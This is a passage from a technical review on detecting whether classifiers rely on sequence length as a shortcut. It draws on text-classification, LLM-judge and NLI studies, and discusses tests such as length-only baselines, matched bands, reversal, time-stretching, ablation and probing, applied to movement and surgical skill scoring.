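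In a second experiment, Baillargeon and colleagues used reviews whose content and length both predicted the label. From a collection of Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, they kept only the negative reviews of at least 90 tokens (words or word pieces) and the positive ones of at most 79. An LSTM trained on these correctly classified 100% of test reviews that followed the same length pattern and 7.0% of those that reversed it. An LSTM trained on the full, unaltered collection correctly classified 95.1% and 94.1% of the same two test sets, respectively.

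The reversed reviews might have differed in content as well as length, so the researchers edited them. They cut the long positive reviews short and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text. Accuracy on these reviews rose from 7.0% to 90.4%. Repeating text adds no information about whether a customer liked a product, so the increase is strong evidence that the LSTM was using length.

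### Transformers with an injected length difference

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, repeated the reversal test with RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. Two of their four datasets contain reviews, from Amazon and Yelp. The other two, MNLI and QNLI, contain pairs of texts, and the model must decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

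For each dataset, they chose one or more length thresholds and removed every training example on the wrong side for its label. In the Yelp data, for example, they kept negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the remaining examples and tested it on examples that followed the pattern, examples that broke it, and the full test set.

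| Dataset | Length agrees with label | Length reversed | Complete test set | Complete test set, after training on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 0% | 53.4% | 94.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 0% | 56.0% | 97.6% |
| MNLI (three classes) | 100% | 13.3% | 34.1% | 82.9% |
| QNLI | 100% | 0% | 46.3% | 91.4% |

On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa behaved as though it had learned only the length threshold. On MNLI it must occasionally have used something else, because the length rule would have been wrong on every reversed example. The last column shows that the same model could learn these tasks well from content. It relied on length because length was easy to extract and perfectly predictive, as the research on easy cues would suggest.

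The imbalance was artificial. For the reviews, Baillargeon and Lamontagne chose the length threshold that best predicted the labels, and the figures for the complete test sets imply that it was right only 53.4% of the time for Amazon and 56.0% for Yelp. Length was therefore almost useless in the original data. They note that most public text datasets do not have such an imbalance. The experiment shows how RoBERTa responds to a perfect length cue, but not how often such a cue occurs.

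They also tested weaker cues by letting the two length distributions overlap.

| Overlap in training | Amazon, length agrees | Amazon, length reversed | Yelp, length agrees | Yelp, length reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (92% and 88%) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

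As the overlap shrank, accuracy rose slightly on examples that followed the pattern and fell steeply on those that broke it. With half the lengths overlapping, RoBERTa did worse than guessing on the reversed reviews. A researcher who tested only on data with the training pattern would have seen 98% or 99% accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem.

At 80% overlap, length already affected RoBERTa, although the LSTM trained on random sequences had ignored it. The models and tasks differed, but the lengths also overlapped in different ways. The lengths of the random sequences came from two bell curves, so most were only weak evidence for either class. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers had removed all positive reviews of more than 200 tokens and all negative ones of fewer than 40, so length alone determined the class of any review outside that range. The amount of overlap is therefore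 not enough to predict how useful length will be. In a movement dataset, even a modest overall correlation between length and score could matter if all the very slow repetitions had the same score.

### Where the transformer learned length

To locate the effect, Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on data with no overlap. The embedding layer turns tokens and their positions into numbers, the encoder's 12 transformer blocks combine information across the text, and the classification head turns the result into a prediction.

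| Part trained | Length agrees | Length reversed | Complete test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| Encoder | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Classification head | 98% | 51% | 77% |

Training the encoder alone reproduced the full effect. Training only the head produced a weaker effect, which suggests that the pretrained encoder already represented length in a form a small layer could use. The head also used content, since it was right for about half the reversed examples, whereas the length rule would have been right for none.

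Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that the embedding layer, which contains the position codes, did not learn length. However, training this layer alone left the model close to chance on all three tests, so it had not learned to judge content either. The result doesn't show that position codes lack information about length, because the encoder could have used the existing codes unchanged.

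A larger version of RoBERTa and two other transformers, Electra and BigBird, gave nearly identical results on the Yelp data. All scored 100% when length agreed with the label and less than 0.03% when that relationship was reversed. Each figure in these experiments comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but a fall from 100% to nearly 0% is far too large to be explained that way.

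### Length differences that nobody injected

Baillargeon and colleagues came across the problem in real data while training recurrent networks to identify catastrophic (very costly) insurance claims from the notes in each file. When they tried to extract the risk factors behind the predictions, they found that the networks relied mainly on the amount of text. Catastrophic claims averaged 300 documents, compared with 50 for benign ones.

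The severity of a claim probably causes much of the extra paperwork, much as a stroke slows a patient's movement. Baillargeon and colleagues acknowledge that length could be a legitimate predictor when new claims have similar lengths. But they wanted to know what made claims expensive, and file length doesn't explain that. They also wanted to give early warnings, and a serious claim may not have a long file yet.

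Essay scoring is closer to movement scoring because the model predicts a grade for a whole performance. Baillargeon and Lamontagne cite a 2021 study by Jeon and Strube as showing that XLNet, another pretrained transformer, used the length of an essay to grade it. Using length may be partly justified, since a longer essay can develop an argument more fully, just as a faster movement can show better recovery on a timed test. But a student who learned that length raised the grade could pad an essay, and a patient could similarly rush an exercise.

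Correcting for length can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* showed this with newer language reward models, which could prefer short, wrong answers. In movement scoring, adding many slow, good squats to the training data to correct a bias against slow squats could similarly create a bias against fast ones.

### The evidence in movement scoring

A brief literature search found no experiment that isolates the effect of recording length on a movement-scoring network. Such an experiment may exist, but the main studies of FMS scoring from IMU data do not include one.

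Spilz and Munz compared three ways of arranging the convolutions, each with one, two or three blocks of layers. The nine resulting networks had macro F1 scores between 0.877 and 0.901 for the squat. All nine received padded repetitions in which length was available, so their similar results don't show whether they used it. Spilz and Munz also did not report how long repetitions with each movement score lasted, so duration may have been a strong predictor or no use at all. Other researchers cannot check because the data are not public for privacy reasons.

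The group's later work provides some indirect evidence. In 2025, Spilz and colleagues trained a convolutional network on orientations resampled to 256 time steps and obtained a macro F1 of 0.923 for the squat. The earlier network, trained on padded raw data, had reached 0.900. In both studies, the same people appeared in the training and test data. Every input to the later network had the same number of time steps, so a score this high is possible without sequence length. The earlier network may still have used length, since a model can rely on one cue even when another would work equally well. The studies also differed in the number of people and sensors, the network design and the treatment of rare scores.

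The 2025 study also added artificial training examples, which should have weakened any link between timing and score. Spilz and colleagues changed the starting posture and the range of motion of each body segment in every real repetition to create versions intended to have scores of 1, 2 and 3, but kept the time course the same. They then selected equal numbers of these versions for each score and person. Among these examples, posture therefore predicted the score well, but a repetition's rhythm and the person's identity predicted it poorly.

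When the researchers left out one person at a time, adding these examples improved the squat results for nearly everyone. Three people's macro F1 scores rose from below 0.6 to above 0.94. This improvement would be expected if the network had previously relied on timing or identity, or if it had seen too few kinds of squat and the artificial examples supplied more. For the hurdle step, results were mixed, and one person's score fell markedly.

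Duration has even less opportunity to affect the squat scores in the 2026 study, because the training labels come from rules applied to reconstructed body movements. Spilz and colleagues simulated 100 raters with slightly different thresholds for each criterion, such as thigh angle, and trained the network to predict what share of them would give each score. Duration can still correlate with these labels if slow people also squat less deeply, but slowness itself cannot lower a simulated rater's score unless a criterion includes speed.

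At least one of the four exercises apparently has a speed criterion, since the simulation includes a setting for velocity thresholds. The label for that exercise depends partly on speed, but after resampling the network receives only a sequence of orientations, with no direct information about how quickly the person moved through them.

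## Tests that hold length fixed, match it or reverse it

Several tests can help show whether a scoring network relies on recording length. Most need only the trained network, its test recordings and the raters' scores.

### What length alone can predict

A length-only baseline is a model that predicts the score from sequence length only. To build one, a researcher fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the lengths and scores of the training recordings, then tests it on the same people and with the same measure as the network. A single length threshold may be too crude, because raters might mark down both rushed and very slow repetitions.

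If the length-only baseline does no better than always predicting the most common score, length alone cannot explain the network's accuracy. If the baseline does almost as well as the network, that accuracy is weak evidence that the network bases its scores on form. But the baseline only shows how well length predicts scores in the dataset, and the network might reach the same accuracy using the movement of the knees and hips.

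Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) in effect ran such a baseline on JIGSAWS in *Towards Unified Surgical Skill Assessment*. They combined four kinds of input, including a single number inversely proportional to the length of the video. They included this number as a rough indicator of skill, not to check for a shortcut, but they also reported how well each input did alone, measured by rank correlation with the surgeons' total ratings.

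| Input | Suturing | Needle passing | Knot tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.803 |
| Visual features | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.729 |
| Robot motion | 0.765 | 0.566 | 0.662 |
| Surgical gestures | 0.603 | 0.200 | 0.762 |
| All four | 0.834 | 0.756 | 0.819 |

For knot tying, completion time alone predicted the total score nearly as well as the complete model did, and better than any other single input. Relying on time may be legitimate here, since the total includes a "time and motion" item, but a correlation of 0.819 on this task is little evidence that a model can judge technique. For needle passing, completion time was a poor predictor, so it cannot account for most of the complete model's result.

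A wide range of durations does not guarantee that duration predicts the score. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suturing videos run from 1,794 to 9,026 frames, or about one to five minutes. The knot-tying videos vary less in length, from 1,014 to 2,727 frames, but their length predicts the rating much better.

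A length-only baseline is especially useful when a model receives length as an explicit input. Rezaei and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish novice from expert performances in videos of one step in cataract surgery. Its 27 summary features included the number of 300-frame clips in the video, which ranged from 3 to 92, and its accuracy was 89.2%. A model trained on the clip count alone would show how much of that accuracy could come from length.

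### Comparing repetitions of similar length

If length predicts the score, the next step is to test whether the network can still rank repetitions that take about the same time. The researcher can sort the test repetitions into narrow duration bands, such as 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, and measure agreement with the raters within each band. The researcher can also take every pair of repetitions whose durations differ by less than 5% but whose scores from the raters differ, and compare how often the network gives the better one the higher score with the 50% expected from guessing.

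Success within the bands shows that the predictions contain information about the score that length does not provide, but length may still affect them. A network could score every slow squat too low by the same full point and still rank the squats within each band perfectly. The researcher should also compare the average error (prediction minus rater's score) across bands. If the network scores fast squats accurately but slow ones too low, it may be penalising slowness.

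Failure within the bands is harder to interpret. If nearly all the slow squats deserve a 1, their scores vary little, and even a good network will have a low correlation. The bands may also be too small. If 600 test squats fall evenly into ten bands and a tenth of the squats deserve a 1, each band has about six of those, and a single person could have performed all six. Wider bands contain more data but allow length to vary again. Comparing pairs uses the data more efficiently, but the same few people can appear in many pairs, so uncertainty should be estimated by resampling people rather than pairs.

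Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used the same idea to evaluate language models. In AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and tends to prefer longer ones. Hu and colleagues compared each answer with a reference from the same length interval. When they re-examined a training method known to lengthen a model's answers, its apparent benefit was smaller with matched references, which suggests that length had inflated the original result.

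### Partial correlation: an invented example

When there are too few repetitions for narrow bands, a researcher can adjust for length statistically. The following numbers are invented. A network scores an exercise in which stronger patients go deeper and take longer, so longer repetitions tend to have higher scores. The correlations are:

- 0.80 between the network's predictions and the true scores
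- 0.85 between the predictions and length
- 0.80 between the true scores and length

The partial correlation measures how well the predictions agree with the true scores after removing what length can explain about each. Let p, s and l be the prediction, true score and length, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line estimates from length are 0.85l for the prediction and 0.80l for the true score, which leave these remainders:

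p − 0.85l, with variance 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775

s − 0.80l, with variance 1 − 0.80² = 0.36

The covariance of the remainders is 0.80 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.12. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations gives

partial correlation = 0.12 / √(0.2775 × 0.36) ≈ 0.38

A network that used only length, plus random noise, would correlate 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 with the true scores. The actual correlation is 0.80, which is 0.12 higher, so the predictions contain more than a straight-line function of length.

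The drop from 0.80 to 0.38 exaggerates the problem, because adjusting for length would lower the correlation even for a network whose errors were unrelated to length. Such a network's predictions would correlate with length only through the true scores, at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and its partial correlation would be about 0.62. The observed 0.38 is well below this, which is evidence that the network relies on length. Its predictions also follow length among repetitions with the same true score, with a partial correlation of (0.85 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.58.

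These correlations still don't prove that the network uses length, because they could also arise if it didn't. Suppose the patient's strength correlates 0.87 with the rater's score, 0.92 with the network's prediction and 0.92 with length, and nothing else connects these three. Multiplying the figures in pairs gives correlations of 0.80 between score and prediction, 0.85 between prediction and length, and 0.80 between score and length, as in the example. The network's predictions would then track strength slightly better than the rater's scores do, and would follow length only because strong patients take longer. To tell this apart from reliance on length, a researcher has to change the length and see whether the prediction changes.

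### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A more elaborate adjustment comes from language-model evaluation. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline model, and a version of GPT-4 judges which answer to each instruction is better. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

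P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / SD) + instruction)

Here logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), d is the difference in length between the two answers, and SD is the standard deviation of d. The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the preference, and tanh makes each further increase in the length difference matter less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and recalculated the win rate.

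They tested the adjustment by asking the baseline model for concise or detailed answers and comparing these with its ordinary answers. Before the adjustment, its win rate ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed; afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

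In movement scoring, the network corresponds to the judge and the repetitions to the answers. A researcher could regress the network's predictions on duration and the raters' scores, then estimate what the predictions would be if every repetition had the same duration. This would correct the reported results but leave the network unchanged. The regression would also need the right form, since a straight line would be wrong if the network penalised both very fast and very slow repetitions.

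*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* points out that the adjustment also requires both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when one kind is missing. For squats, the data must include fast and slow repetitions at each score. If every squat that deserves a 1 is slow, the regression can only extrapolate how the network would score a fast squat that deserves the same score.

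Dubois and colleagues also considered averaging the win rate over two groups of answers, those longer and those shorter than the baseline's. This resembles scoring within duration bands, and it becomes unstable when one group is small. To test how easily each method could be exploited, they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. This raised the win rate by 40.8 points under the two-group method and 8.5 points under the regression. The regression's increase was this small only because they had limited the size of φ. Without that limit, the regression attributed the failures to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The same error could occur in movement data without any cheating. If patients abandon repetitions that are going badly, an adjustment for length may attribute the low scores to the shortness of the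 recordings.

Length can also reflect real quality, so adjusting for it can remove some of the quality a judge should reward. Hu, Song and colleagues found that the judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones, and that longer answers contained more information. When they repeated an answer three times, which added length but no information, its win rate fell below 50%, so at least in this case the judge was not rewarding length for its own sake. In movement scoring, adjusting for length can likewise remove the effects of impairment when impairment makes people slow.

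### Reversing the usual link

A reversed-length test uses recordings that reverse the usual relationship between length and score. If low scores usually go with slow squats, the researcher collects slow squats with high scores and fast squats with low ones, then compares the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on squats that follow the usual pattern.

When Baillargeon and Lamontagne reversed length in text, they also tested models trained without the artificial length cue as a control. The accuracy of these models differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between the two sets on each of the four datasets, so the reversed examples were not simply harder.

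Movement studies need a similar control, because a slow, excellent squat may be unusual in other ways. The person might be tall, cautious or recovering from an injury. If a network trained on data without a length cue also does badly on the reversed squats, the tested network's poor results on them do not show that it relies on length. Raters may also agree less about such squats, so their agreement is worth checking separately.

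Similar accuracy on both sets is good evidence that length has little influence, provided the reversed set is large enough. Ordinary test sets often contain too few exceptions to the pattern. Suppose 170 of 200 test squats follow the pattern and 30 break it. A network that is right for 98% of the first group and 25% of the second still has an overall accuracy of 87%. The 25% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points even if all 30 squats come from different people, and a larger one if they come from only five.

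### Changing the length of a single repetition

The most direct test is to change the length of a repetition, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure how the score changes. Each repetition is compared with an altered version of itself, so differences in build, skill and laboratory cancel out.

The simplest change is to add idle time by copying a stretch of quiet standing from the same recording and placing it before or after the movement. Real standing is better than zeros because it contains gravity and ordinary sensor noise. The researcher can also shorten the recording by trimming existing idle time. Neither change affects how the person squats, so the squat score should stay the same.

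Stretching or compressing a recording changes the pace of the movement as well as its length. Joint positions or orientations only need to be interpolated to more or fewer time steps, but raw sensor data also need rescaling. If the thigh rotates 90° in one second and we interpolate the gyroscope data to twice as many rows without halving the angular velocities, the new recording describes a rotation of 180°. In accelerometer data, the part of the signal caused by movement needs a corresponding correction, while the part caused by gravity must stay the same. If the rescaling is wrong, a network might react to the error instead of the change in speed.

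Using both kinds of change can help identify the cue:

| Adding idle time changes the score | Stretching changes the score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network uses recording length, and perhaps also pace |
| No | Yes | It uses pace |
| Yes | No | It responds to the idle time or to where the movement sits in the recording |
| No | No | Neither has much influence over the range tested |

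The changes should happen before the network's usual preprocessing. Even then, some tests are uninformative. If a network receives only joint orientations resampled to 256 time steps, uniform stretching leaves its input almost unchanged, so the network will pass the test regardless of what it has learned. Adding idle time can still change its input.

The researcher should compare the size of the effect with the association between length and score in the training data. Suppose scores in the training data fall by an average of 0.3 points for each extra second. If stretching a squat by a second lowers its predicted score by 0.28 points, the network has learned nearly all of that association as an effect of timing. A drop of 0.02 points would mean it has learned very little of it. The researcher should also report how many repetitions change class, because large changes in opposite directions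 can average out to nearly zero.

The main objection is that artificially stretched movements are unnatural. People who squat slowly may pause, wobble or shift their weight, while a stretched fast squat is smooth and slow throughout. Some movements, such as the airborne part of a jump, cannot be slowed without breaking the laws of physics. A changed score might then mean only that the recording is unlike anything in the network's training data. Staying within each person's natural range of speeds reduces this problem. If the score also changes when a recording is stretched and then compressed back to its original length, interpolation is part of the cause.

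Researchers can vary recording length without creating artificial movements by asking the same people to squat at several speeds, perhaps with a metronome, and having raters score every repetition. Form may change with speed, so the comparison has to allow for any change in the raters' scores.

In some tests, changing the recording's length should change the score. If a task on the Action Research Arm Test takes four seconds and earns a 3, stretching it to six seconds should lower the score to 2, because it then exceeds the time limit for a 3. The same applies to the pattern-cutting task on which Yanik, Kruger and colleagues (2022) trained a network in *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning*, since the task's official score depends on time as well as precision. A network that ignores a required change fails the test, as does one that responds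 to an irrelevant change, so before running the test the researcher should use the rubric to decide how much each score ought to change.

### Scoring from two-second windows

Another approach is to give the network short windows of equal length, so that its input doesn't include the length of the whole recording. In an early example, *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation* (Wang and Majewicz Fey, 2018) divided JIGSAWS motion data into two-second windows of 60 time steps, with a new window starting every second. A convolutional network then classified each window as novice, intermediate or expert. These labels came from the surgeons' reported hours of experience with surgical robots.

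| Window | Suturing | Needle passing | Knot tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 93.0% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| 2 seconds | 93.4% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| 3 seconds | 94.1% | 90.3% | 86.8% |

The network could not have counted the time steps of the whole trial, so high accuracy on this test does not require the trial's total length. A different network trained on complete recordings might still use length. This network could have used pace, because its input included linear and angular velocities.

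Length can also affect the results through the number of windows. With these settings, the shortest suturing trial gives 58 windows from each set of robot arms and the longest gives 299. If novices are slower, they supply more of the training windows, which encourages the network to predict "novice" when it is unsure. Slow trials also count for more when accuracy is calculated over windows. Taking the same number of windows from every trial would avoid both problems. Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019) did this with video in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, averaging predictions from 25 evenly spaced snippets of about six seconds each.

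Every window in the 2018 study had the same label as its whole trial, which is questionable if a surgeon makes one serious mistake in an otherwise good performance. Funke and colleagues trained their network on ten snippets at a time, so only the combined prediction had to match the label. Short windows are even less suitable for a single squat, because a window may miss the only fault.

The larger problem is that the network could have relied on recognising individual surgeons. Wang and Majewicz Fey used the JIGSAWS "LOSO" split, which leaves out trials rather than surgeons, so the same surgeons appear in both training and testing. There were only eight surgeons, and each had one experience label for all their trials, so recognising a surgeon's habits from two seconds of motion would have been enough to predict the label.

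### Results on unseen surgeons

Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, because they combined short windows with unseen surgeons. They predicted the six JIGSAWS ratings for suturing from windows of 50 time steps, about 1.7 seconds. The figures are average rank correlations with the human ratings.

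| Network | Input | Known surgeons, new trials | Unseen surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | Video | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| LSTM | Robot motion | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Dual LSTM | Both | 0.857 | 0.671 |
| CNN | Video | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Transformer | Video | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| Transformer | Robot motion | 0.560 | −0.013 |
| Dual transformer | Both | 0.808 | 0.654 |

The video CNN ranked first on known surgeons but sixth on unseen ones. The motion transformer lost all its predictive value on unseen surgeons, as would happen if it had learned to recognise individuals. The video CNN-LSTM performed about as well on both groups, so short windows can contain information about skill that carries over to new surgeons. This result calls for some caution because the CNN-LSTM was the best of seven networks tested on only eight people.

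The CNN-LSTM's predictions for unseen surgeons had a correlation of 0.848 with the "time and motion" rating, although no window shows how long the trial lasted. The network may have used the pace of the hands, and it may also have estimated general skill, since a trial's ratings tend to be similar across the six items. Hu, Ranne and colleagues acknowledge that some items, such as "flow of operation", need a longer view than a window provides.

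Other results on unseen surgeons vary widely. The snippet network by Funke and colleagues correctly classified 95.1% of knot-tying trials by known surgeons when it used optical flow, a representation of movement between video frames. Yanik and colleagues list its accuracy on unseen surgeons as 63.0%, compared with about 44% for always answering "novice". They also report that the accuracy of a method based on the regularity of the motion fell from almost 100% to an average of 83.8% over the three tasks, while that of their own network fell only from 97.5% to 94.6%. The complete model by Liu and colleagues, which predicts ratings, had an average correlation of 0.80 in ordinary four-fold testing and 0.57 on unseen surgeons.

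Rezaei and colleagues reported the highest of these accuracies on unseen surgeons in 2026, an average of 96.90%. This is strong evidence that their model does not work mainly by recognizing surgeons. It could still be using length, because it combines clips from the whole video and longer videos have more clips. Fixed windows would remove that cue, and testing on unseen surgeons would still guard against recognition.

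All these results depend on very few people. JIGSAWS has only two experts and two intermediates, so leaving out one expert forces the network to learn what expertise looks like from the other. Funke and colleagues considered the dataset too small for meaningful tests of learned models on unseen surgeons. *Surgical Skill Assessment via Video Semantic Aggregation* (2022) found that results varied more for unseen surgeons than for known ones when training was repeated with different random seeds, so it recommended comparing methods on known surgeons. That may help when choosing between network designs, but a stable result on known surgeons can still depend on the network recognising them.

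## What removing features and reading explanations can show

Researchers can also find out what a network relies on through an ablation, in which they remove or neutralise one input or component and measure the change in performance. They can do this for recording length in two ways. They can remove length but keep the movement, for example by converting the data to joint orientations and resampling every repetition to the same number of time steps. Or they can erase the movement but keep the length, for example by replacing a 240-step squat with 240 rows of random noise and a 600-step squat with 600 rows. In both cases, they keep the raters' scores and train a new network of the same design on the altered recordings.

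Training on noise resembles a length-only baseline, but it also tests whether this design and its preprocessing let length through. Together, the two ablations have four possible outcomes:

| Accuracy without length | Accuracy on noise of the original length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No better than the most common score | Length predicts little by itself, and the network does not need it |
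| Unchanged | High | Movement and length each suffice, so the original network could have used either |
| Lower | High | Length probably contributed to the original accuracy |
| Lower | No better than the most common score | The removal damaged the movement data, or length helps only in combination with movement |

The second outcome is the awkward one. It shows that a network can manage without length, but not that the original network did.

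The noise should have the same average and spread in every recording. If the researcher matches it to each recording's own spread, the gyroscope columns will vary more for fast squats and reveal their pace. Shuffling the rows of the real recording has the same problem, because it keeps all the measured speeds. Resampling can also reveal length, because noise stretched from 120 rows to 256 is smoother than noise squeezed from 600 to 256. Real movement is already smooth, so a network may detect length more easily in resampled noise than in resampled squats.

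### Baselines that hide part of the question

The best-known baselines of this kind come from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should usually be unable to tell. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table compares its test accuracy on five of the datasets with the best published results at the time.

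| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.28% | 69.00% | 89.3% |
| SPR | 65.44% | 86.57% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | 60.04% | 66.56% | 77.3% |
| SICK | 56.87% | 56.87% | 84.6% |
| DPR | 49.95% | 49.95% | 49.5% |

On SPR, the network without the premise beat every published system that had it. On SICK, it gave every example the most common label. The SICK hypotheses may still contain a cue that the network failed to learn because the dataset is fairly small.

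Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the cues in SNLI to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. They often used negation for contradictions and added a purpose or cause for neutral sentences. Length was also a cue. Neutral hypotheses had a median of 9 tokens, while 60% of the hypotheses that followed from the premise had 7 or fewer, possibly because workers made them by deleting words.

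To test whether full models benefited from such cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into examples that a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The easy examples made up 67% of the test set and about 72% of this model's correct answers, so they contributed only slightly more than their share, although Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to them. The gap of about 21 points between the two scores is better evidence that the model benefited from the cues, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. The 72.7% score also shows that the model made considerable use of the premise.

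The same division would work for squats. A researcher could train a network on noise of the same length as each recording, then compare the real network's accuracy on the repetitions the noise network got right with its accuracy on those it got wrong. But training only on the hard repetitions would be risky. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new cue.

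A classifier can still predict the label from the hypothesis alone when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI was 72% accurate on SNLI and 88% accurate on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

### Removing a feature with and without retraining

Testing the original network on altered recordings is quicker than retraining, but the results can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a standard image network that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore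 came from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen, and only a small part came from the loss of information.

Something similar can happen when a squat network is fed pure noise. It might give every noise recording a 1 because none looks like a squat. If its scores instead fell steadily as the noise got longer, that would be good evidence that length can affect its output. The absence of such a pattern would be weak evidence that length has no effect, since the network may respond to length only when the rest of the recording looks normal.

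Retraining solves this problem but introduces another, because the new network is not the one under investigation. A large drop in accuracy after retraining suggests that the removed information was useful. No drop can mean that it was useless or that something else in the recording carries the same information. Hooker and colleagues show why retraining is needed, using a linear model with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative. When they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that those inputs mattered. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12, or 75% of the inputs, were gone and they began removing informative ones. They note that accuracy may also hold until the last of a set of redundant inputs is removed.

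Redundancy is a serious problem for length, because pace often accompanies it. Suppose l is +1 for a short recording and −1 for a long one, p is +1 for high angular velocity and −1 for low, and the two always agree. A network computes

z = 0.5·l + 0.5·p

and gives a high score when z is positive. Setting l to zero halves z but leaves its sign unchanged, so accuracy stays exactly the same. Setting p to zero does the same. Someone who tried each ablation separately and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither cue mattered, although the network uses nothing else. Removing both would expose this, as would recording the change in z. Resampling raw sensor data is an ablation of this incomplete kind, because it removes the number of rows and leaves the velocities.

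### Finding length inside the network

Researchers sometimes look for a cue in a network's hidden layers instead of its input. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict the recording's length from the values in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about length, but later layers may not use it. Suppose a layer has two units, one for form and one for length, and the final score is twice the form unit's value. A probe would recover length perfectly, but changing the length unit would not change the score.

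RoBERTa is a real example. Its pretrained encoder apparently represented length in a usable form, but after Baillargeon and Lamontagne fine-tuned the model on unaltered reviews, length made little difference to its accuracy.

A probe can also predict length when the layer has no separate information about it. If the layer represents only form, and form correlates −0.6 with length, a linear probe can explain 36% of the variation in length. Testing the probe among repetitions with the same score reduces this problem.

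To show that the network uses length, the researcher has to intervene. One way is to take a fast and a slow squat with the same score, replace the part of the slow squat's hidden values that encodes length with the fast squat's, and run the remaining layers. If the score rises, the network was using that part. If it doesn't, length may still affect the output through other parts of the network. The probe's direction may also overlap with form, in which case the swap changes both length and form.

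### Why a heat map can miss length

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input value influenced a prediction, and often display the results as a heat map. For a movement recording, the map has a cell for each sensor at each time step. The recording's length has no cell because it is the total number of time steps.

For methods based on gradients, this can hide a shortcut completely. Suppose a network masks the padding and computes

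z = a·form(x) + b·n

where x stands for the sensor values and n for the number of real time steps. The gradient of z with respect to x is a times the gradient of form(x), and b does not appear in it. The heat map therefore looks the same whether length has no influence on the score or dominates it. If the network instead detects length from the edge of the padding, the map may highlight that edge, and an analyst could easily take it for interest in the end of the squat.

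Heat maps are also open to more general doubts. Hooker and colleagues developed their retraining procedure to grade attribution methods. The better the method, the more accuracy should fall when the pixels it ranks highest are removed. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking, although two that combine many noisy estimates did much better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the procedure itself has a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the maps. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a paper on text classifiers, cites research in which different methods explained the same input differently, and in which their success at finding shortcuts varied with the type of shortcut.

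### A gradient-based detector for time series

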